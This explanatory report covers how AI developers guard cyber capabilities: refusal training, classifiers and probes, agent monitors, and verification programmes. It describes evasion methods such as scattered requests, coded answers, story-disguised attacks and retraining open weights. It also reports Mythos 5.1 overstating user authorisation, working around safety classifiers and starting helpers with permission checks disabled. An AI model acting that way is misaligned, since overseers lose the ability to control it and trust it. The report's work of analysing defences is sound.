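Refusal training mainly burdens defenders whom the developer hasn't verified. The model may refuse to write a proof of concept for a programmer who wants to know whether a bug is dangerous, and OpenAI said before Astra's release that it expected more friction than it ultimately intended. The developer can reduce this burden later by changing which requests the model refuses or by widening access, because refusal training doesn't remove the model's skill.

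Filtering training data makes the model worse at the task for everyone, including a trusted maintainer who needs to confirm a flaw. Checking the maintainer's identity can't restore what the training left out. Moonshot's test measured exploit development, so it can't show how much filtering harmed the model's ability to find and repair flaws.

In return, defenders can run the filtered model on their own machines without asking permission. Hugging Face's staff relied on this advantage of open-weight models in July. Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Both benefits depend on the model still being good at security work, so more thorough filtering would reduce them.

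### What survives release of the weights

An attacker who runs a model on private machines bypasses the developer's classifiers and account checks. The developer also can't switch on the stricter boundary for risky accounts. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that developers are also less able to monitor use or update safeguards once a model's files have spread widely.

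A copy of a model's weights includes its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and may weaken or remove those refusals. The model's underlying cyber skills are then fully available. A score such as Astra's 91.5% would therefore be little evidence that a model with public weights is safe.

Filtering holds up better after release because there is no hidden skill for a user to unlock. But someone could still train the model on the missing material, or supply some of it with each request, as Saebo and colleagues did with their proofs of concept. An attacker could also choose another model. On Moonshot's own test, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, more than K3.1 Pro. Retraining a model of this size would take considerable computing power, but attackers have little reason to do so when it already solves 81% of the tasks.

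## Classifiers that check requests and answers as they happen

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, classifiers can automatically check each request before the model answers and each answer before the user receives it.

The most dependable classifiers are themselves language models, so they are expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking all traffic with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost. Developers therefore run a cheap check on everything and use the expensive one only on the small share of traffic that looks risky.

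### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's system starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether a message concerns cybersecurity or the other closely guarded area, biology and chemistry. A request for a soup recipe gets no further checks, but one about the web shop's faulty login page goes on to the second tier, whether it comes from the maintainer or an intruder.

The second tier is a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It works out which category of threat, if any, the main model's response falls into. The system blocks high-risk responses and releases the rest. The maintainer would normally get a patch for the login page. An unverified user who asked for a chain of exploits would get nothing, even if the main model had written one.

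A flag from the first tier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so OpenAI can make the first tier sensitive. That tier runs more than one topic classifier and passes a message on if any of them flags it.

In July 2026, OpenAI published results for this design on the GPT-5.6 models. The test cases were deliberately hard, and included borderline requests from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The lower figure suggests that cyber misuse is harder to recognise, but with such hard cases it doesn't mean that one in five ordinary attacks gets through.

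For cybersecurity, OpenAI also gave separate figures of 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for the model's answers. The overall figure is higher than both, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss only about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), but the system missed 19.4%. Assuming all three figures describe the same cases, the prompt check also missed about 96% of what the answer check missed, so the problem of correlated layers also occurs within a single safeguard.

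Longer attacks give monitors more chances to stop them. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can involve hundreds of steps. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with it on. After OpenAI added defences against this particular jailbreak, the model solved none. Even a monitor with only an independent 1% chance of stopping an attack at each step would stop 87% of attacks that needed 200 steps.

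OpenAI also reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This figure counts everything the safeguards blocked, which could include much harmless activity. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some harmless users, so it gave users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model.

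### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that it uses to produce the next piece of text. An activation classifier, also called a probe, looks for signs of harm in these numbers instead of in the text. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

risk score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

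Probes need little extra computation because the main model has already computed their input, x. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on all layers of an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

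OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6 and kept them for Astra. If the activations suggest the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest. Otherwise the answer resumes, and a legitimate user should notice only a delay. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers for each one. It pauses answers this way only for higher-risk uses.

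A probe that runs during an answer has to classify unfinished text. An answer about a login flaw might open with the same paragraph whether it goes on to explain a repair or an attack. Because the training labels describe whole exchanges, ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that shared opening as suspicious.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. They also focused training on the points where the probe was most confident of harm, which let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange later became harmful. Each change reduced the success rate of attacks, and the two together worked best.

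### Watching what the agent does

The classifiers described so far look for misuse by the user. With Astra, OpenAI added a separate monitor for when an agent exceeds its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor examines the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation.

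This monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In some products the user can review what happened and resume the task, but some conversations, including those stopped through the API (the interface that other software uses to reach the model), cannot be resumed.

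An agent may also try to get around the checks to finish its job. Anthropic reported that, in rare cases during internal use, its model Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own.

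### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

Anthropic's earlier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about harmful and acceptable content, and used it to generate training examples. When threats change, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use widely.

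Cunningham and colleagues also found that attackers could evade it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. The researchers built an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. This was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing power. They then reduced the computing power needed by putting a lighter classifier in front of it, and reduced it further by using a probe for that first stage.

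People tried to break each version by finding a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
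| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. There is only weak evidence that it also resists attacks better than the previous version. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the earlier version's rate. The final system also refused slightly more traffic. A clean result from the bounty programme would not guarantee that a system is secure, because skilled testers outside the programme had broken the earlier version with a universal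 jailbreak, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

A better reason to expect the probe to help is that it makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

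All these tests used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cost savings should carry over to cybersecurity, but the error rates may not, because harmful cyber requests look much like routine security work and ordinary programming.

### Google DeepMind's cyber probes

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested probes on cyber requests. Their probes check users' messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash but not its replies. The researchers compared them with language models prompted to detect attacks, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The table shows the probe they selected for further experiments, with a simple linear probe for comparison.

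| Test material | Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | Wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
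| Conversations that turn into attacks | Missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that an AI model has disguised as stories | Missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole text. These prompts contained entire code repositories, so one harmful request barely changed the average. The selected probe averages its score over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which reduced the miss rate from 99.13% to 3.03% without training on long prompts.

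Disguised attacks remained a serious problem. The selected probe missed more than two in five of the stories. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Using both gave the best results. The system releases a request if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and had a lower overall error, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

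Security professionals bear most of the false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. The selected probe flagged harmless security requests nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, partly because of how the researchers chose to set its threshold. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and only 2 to false positives on harmless security requests. Most users rarely send anything that resembles an attack, so a company can satisfy them with a system that often interrupts defenders.

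### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate classifier may block more legitimate requests than attacks. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are malicious. The first tier flags 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the others:

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 malicious requests flagged
- 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995 legitimate requests flagged

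The second tier examines only these 50,094 requests. It confirms 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the legitimate ones:

- 99 × 0.95 ≈ 94 malicious requests blocked
- 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 legitimate requests blocked

If the developer used the first tier alone and blocked everything it flagged, the results would be very different:

| System | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
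|---|---|---|---|
| First tier alone | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |
| Both tiers | 94 | 6 | 500 |

The second tier lets through five more attacks but spares about 49,500 legitimate requests. It also saves money, because the expensive model checks only 5% of the traffic, close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe forwarded.

Even with both tiers, about five out of six blocked requests are legitimate. This share depends on how common attacks are. With 1,000 malicious requests instead of 100, the same system would block about 940 attacks and still about 500 legitimate requests, so most blocks would be correct. If a developer publishes only the share of traffic it blocks, readers cannot tell how many of the blocks were mistakes.

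Across all legitimate traffic, 500 wrongful blocks is only 0.05% of requests. But if 10,000 of those requests came from people doing security work, and all the wrongful blocks fell on them, 5% of their requests would be wrongly blocked, a hundred times the average rate. An agent that sends many requests during one task would eventually be blocked.

### Claude Fable's fallback model

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as open to everyone and equipped with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Much of the practical difference between them comes from Fable's classifiers.

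When those classifiers flag a cyber request, the less capable fallback model for cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and the conversation continues with Opus unless the user switches back. Programmers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and without it the flagged request stops.

For someone with a harmless request, an answer from Opus is usually better than no answer. An attacker doesn't get Fable's stronger skills, but can learn from the notice that a particular wording failed. The arrangement is only as safe as the fallback model, so Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

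When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it published a test in which the classifiers blocked flagged requests without any fallback, and Fable made no progress on the hacking tasks. The test didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so it shows that the classifiers recognise open attacks but not whether they recognise disguised ones.

The classifiers examine everything that Fable reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. This is awkward for people who investigate intrusions, as Hugging Face's staff found in July with other providers' guardrails.

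### The safety margin

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. A developer worried about missing attacks can lower this threshold, but the system then also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the range where these requests fall the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

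Suppose the developer in the illustrative example adds a margin by making the second tier more cautious, so that it confirms 99% of the flagged malicious requests but also 5% of the flagged legitimate ones. It now blocks 98 attacks instead of 94, and 2,500 legitimate requests instead of 500. That is about 500 more wrongful blocks for each additional attack blocked. This may be a reasonable trade-off if one successful attack could shut down a power grid, but not if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

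The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may only get an attacker into the margin, where the newly available answers are mostly harmless, and an attacker needs a stronger one to reach the dangerous material. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. This is the company's own assessment, and the argument depends on where it draws the line around dangerous requests.

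The margin covers much of what Anthropic's policy calls low-risk dual use and some of what it calls benign. Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of these requests. Google DeepMind's researchers made a different trade-off and weighted a false positive on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The two systems aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic was guarding a much more capable model and could answer with Opus instead of refusing.

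### The complaints of June 2026

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covered safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). Anthropic also said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the other sessions.

Security specialists objected that the average hid the effect on them. *Claude Fable 5*, from CovertSwarm, a company that carries out authorised attacks for its clients, says that "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine tasks, including incident response, detection and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8.

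Lee was describing his first tests, so his experience can't show how often this happened to others. It fits a classifier that reacts more to the subject of a request than to its danger. A few weeks later, Anthropic said any blocks on benign work such as incident response were likely to be false positives.

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. On 30 June it explained the safety margin, saying it had known that the false positives would frustrate users but had accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. This answers the complaint that the blocks were careless, but a security team still can't tell from it what share of their work Fable will refuse.

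After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, which led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In the short term, this made false alarms more common and extended them to programmers who might not be doing security work.

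Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Blocks could fall this much without weakening the safeguards if most of the earlier ones were mistakes. In the illustrative example, 55% fewer blocks would mean 267 instead of 594, and those 267 could still include all 94 attacks.

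The November figure isn't directly comparable with the one from launch. At launch Anthropic counted sessions across several topics, while the November figure compares blocked requests. The classifiers had also changed in between. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5.2 doesn't give a current share of sessions.

That page suggests that false positives are still a problem in cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the areas where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026: biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. The page also says that Fable can help with routine security tasks, but that users should expect "high fallback rates".

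## How security professionals qualify for wider access

Security professionals who are repeatedly blocked can ask the developer to relax some of the restrictions. They have to prove who they are, protect their accounts, describe their work and promise to stay within what they are authorised to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes, and both rewrote the rules several times during 2026.

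### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could go through an automated identity check. Researchers and teams who wanted more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

In April, OpenAI announced that it would expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with higher tiers of access for people willing to undergo more checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

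The checks became stricter as the models improved. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced that individuals using the most permissive models would need stronger account protection from 1 June. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing. OpenAI later reported that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

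### How an individual applies to OpenAI

Suppose the person who maintains the web shop wants to join Daybreak Blue. Applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI then takes them through these steps:

1. The maintainer switches on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. It requires two secure ways to sign in, and for Daybreak at least one must be a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone.
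2. The maintainer saves a set of recovery keys and signs in again.
3. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the maintainer's identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this includes a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the device.
4. The maintainer chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the account. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

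The hardware key protects against phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake login page and steals what they type. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the website where the user registered it, so an attacker gets nothing useful from a fake page. A passkey (a digital credential that replaces a password) saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because OpenAI requires one that nobody can copy to another device.

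If the maintainer disables Advanced Account Security or removes the only qualifying key, OpenAI may withdraw access. The maintainer would then have to repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of success. A maintainer who loses a key and has to use a recovery key waits 48 hours, and one who has lost every sign-in method and recovery key may never get the account back.

### How an organisation joins Daybreak

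Organisations apply through an administrator. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's review of whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI then approves the organisation for Blue, Red or both. Governments have a separate application route.

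An organisation with Red access must enforce single sign-on, so employees reach the service through their company login. The employer can then apply the same login rules to everyone and remove a departing employee's access in one place. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. By default, software can reach that model only from internet addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole an access key would also need a way into the organisation's network.

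After an organisation is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, so the organisation can keep its ordinary programmers under the standard safeguards. In Codex, a user who signs in through ChatGPT also has to switch Daybreak on before making a request.

Every applicant must agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. It prohibits breaking into or disrupting systems, and covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit authority to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers, although companies can apply to a separate partner programme for that.

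This promise is a legal attestation, a formal statement for which the applicant is responsible. OpenAI can't check the paperwork behind every penetration test, but a false statement gives it clear grounds to act. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out its options, including making a user sign in again, reducing quotas, moving an account to a lower tier and removing access.

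### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, the company divided it into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. The table summarises the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
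| Intended for | Security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

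Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. These keys are secret codes that let software use the model, and replacing them this often means a stolen one would stop working within a week. From 15 December, Anthropic will also require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys.

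Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants also need evidence of their work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted document or client reference from the past year.

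Specialized Access is for work that Red Team Access still doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some of these controls, but its software enforces others. In Claude Console, the company's service for programmers, a workspace gets wider access only once its API key settings comply. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the wider access until it is back within the limit.

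All tiers initially cover internal use, which means work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also includes independent bug bounty research, where software owners pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic distinguishes between three arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed.
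- In a constrained product, clients use a tool that runs Claude in the background, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these applications only for Defense Access.
- An unconstrained product gives clients more control, for example by letting them prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept these applications.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic describes direct access as the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model. By contrast, a hospital that receives only a patch from a security product can't ask the product's underlying model for an exploit.

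Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits.

### Why zero data retention makes oversight harder

Some customers, especially in regulated industries, want zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't compare it with earlier ones, and an investigator can't see what led up to a warning. This helps an attacker who splits an operation into harmless-looking pieces.

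Anthropic requires data retention in the Cyber Verification Program by default. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it imposed 30 days' retention on all traffic, overriding earlier agreements with customers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The company would log any human access to the data and would not use it for training. It has since exempted some organisations, which can use their wider access for internal work with zero data retention.

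Cloud platforms create a related problem. Many companies reach Claude or GPT models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request made this way. It said it might limit access to permissive models on such platforms and for customers with zero data retention.

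Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company applies the same data retention policies wherever a customer uses the model, but each platform has to support them. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic staff review automated warnings, which the verification programme normally requires. For now, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there, so other customers can't use it even if they are willing to let Anthropic keep their data.

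Anthropic's proposed compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers keep the activity data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems look for misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, warnings go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This should work well if a thief has taken over an employee's account and the employer wants to stop the misuse, but it gives much weaker protection if the employer is the one misusing the model. The system was not yet generally available at the start of December.

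Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI decides on separately. API projects with zero data retention generally need an additional arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### How many defenders should get access?

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on wider access for security professionals. Anthropic had just trained Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally.

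The best argument for this approach is that a few organisations can protect very many people. If the makers of an operating system fix its flaws before attackers have a comparable model, everyone who installs the update benefits without needing access to Mythos. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that wider release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

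OpenAI's action plan of 29 April argued that limiting these tools to a very small number of approved partners would miss the main problem, because attackers could already use existing models and stronger ones would spread. Hospitals, water utilities and local governments all have their own systems to defend. An update from a large software company won't fix a mistake in a web shop's own login page, for instance. OpenAI wanted to reach as many legitimate defenders as possible, with stricter vetting for more powerful tools. It proposed objective criteria such as identity checks, because it did not think a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

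Anthropic and OpenAI both expected rivals to catch up. Anthropic thought many would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The two companies disagreed about how to use that time. Anthropic's approach makes more sense if a few software makers can fix the most dangerous flaws and each additional user adds a serious risk of misuse. OpenAI's approach makes more sense if much of the danger lies in systems that only their owners can repair, and if vetting and monitoring stop most abuse.

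Their practices differed less than these arguments did. In April, OpenAI offered broad access to existing models with relaxed safeguards, but it initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, its more permissive model, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both using selective access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Google also uses selective access, with a separate tier for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

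Anthropic is now more open than OpenAI in one respect, because individuals can apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for users with Daybreak Red, and individuals can't apply for that tier.

OpenAI has also found it hard to avoid deciding centrally who gets access. Its criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of judgement. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret may make them harder to cheat, but it means a rejected applicant can't tell whether the criteria were objective.

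### Good intentions and stolen accounts

An identity check establishes who someone is, but a verified penetration tester can still attack a system without permission. Requiring evidence of past work makes it harder to invent a professional identity, but neither check can predict what someone will do next. The main benefit of verification is that it removes anonymity. A user who abuses the model risks losing access under their real name and can't open another account with a new email address.

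Trusted accounts are attractive targets because anyone who takes one over gets its wider permissions. Hardware keys are a strong defence against stolen passwords, but they protect only the login. Malicious software on the account holder's computer might still use a session that is already open, so OpenAI also compares suspicious activity with threat intelligence to find compromised accounts.

Customers share some of the responsibility. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a company is not ready to use cyber AI just because a vendor has admitted it. Anthropic advises organisations to treat each tier like any other privileged access, and to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks. OpenAI recommends that security agents work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet.

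These measures should make abuse rarer and easier to trace, but they can't justify removing every safeguard for verified users. Both companies keep some in place.

### Who gets left out, and who has to wait

Vetting tends to favour people with a public record. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company three hours later. Early approvals seemed to depend on published research, conference talks or a security firm with customers. This evidence is limited and comes from the old, single-level programme, but the current requirements for the Red Team Access tier have a similar effect, because they exclude even talented testers who work alone.

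Location also affects access, since Daybreak isn't available in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons an organisation might not qualify, including the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest defender can do little about their country's laws.

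Mistakes in vetting can also hurt legitimate users. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Delay is most serious during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, uses the title phrase for the friction caused when guardrails for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. When a model refuses to explain a piece of malicious code, an analyst has to do the work by hand, while an attacker with an unrestricted model loses no time. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch models in July, but Bianco points out that most organisations lack it.

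OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to reach smaller defenders without giving each of them direct access. OpenAI's action plan proposes working through security vendors and other trusted intermediaries. The company has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, starting in the United States. SecurityBrief Asia reports that a pilot will give public-sector and water-system defenders training and hands-on support. Anthropic is building Mythos into security products that people already use. These measures may help a small water utility more than direct access to a powerful model that nobody there has time to operate. They do less for an independent researcher outside the United States who needs to work with the model directly.

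It is best for organisations to apply before an emergency. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, so an organisation that applies only after finding an intruder faces a target wait of two days, while one already approved can start at once. But many small organisations would call in an outside security firm, which needs its own permission to use the models for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on each client service in about a week, and OpenAI directs firms to its partner programme. A hospital would therefore do well to ask its security firm, before an incident, whether it has this permission.

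Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse requests and keep a fallback model ready, or use one that doesn't refuse. This is sensible even for verified users, since OpenAI and Anthropic warn that legitimate work may still be blocked after approval.

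## How access levels change what is blocked

Once a developer has approved a user, the account's access level can change which model answers, how readily that model refuses, and which classifiers can block the request. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, users get more permissive tools in return for stronger verification, scope controls and oversight. The same approval can allow nearly all of one kind of security work but almost none of another.

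### One request at three levels

Suppose the maintainer of the web shop has found the mistake in the login page and wants to confirm that an intruder could exploit it. That would justify an urgent repair, and the maintainer could repeat the test afterwards to check the patch. The maintainer asks GPT-6 Astra for a proof of concept to run on a private copy of the shop.

With standard access, the classifiers will probably block the request, because it is for a way to exploit a flaw and nothing in the text proves that the sender owns the shop. The maintainer can still get an explanation of the flaw and a patch, since Astra answers almost all requests for analysis.

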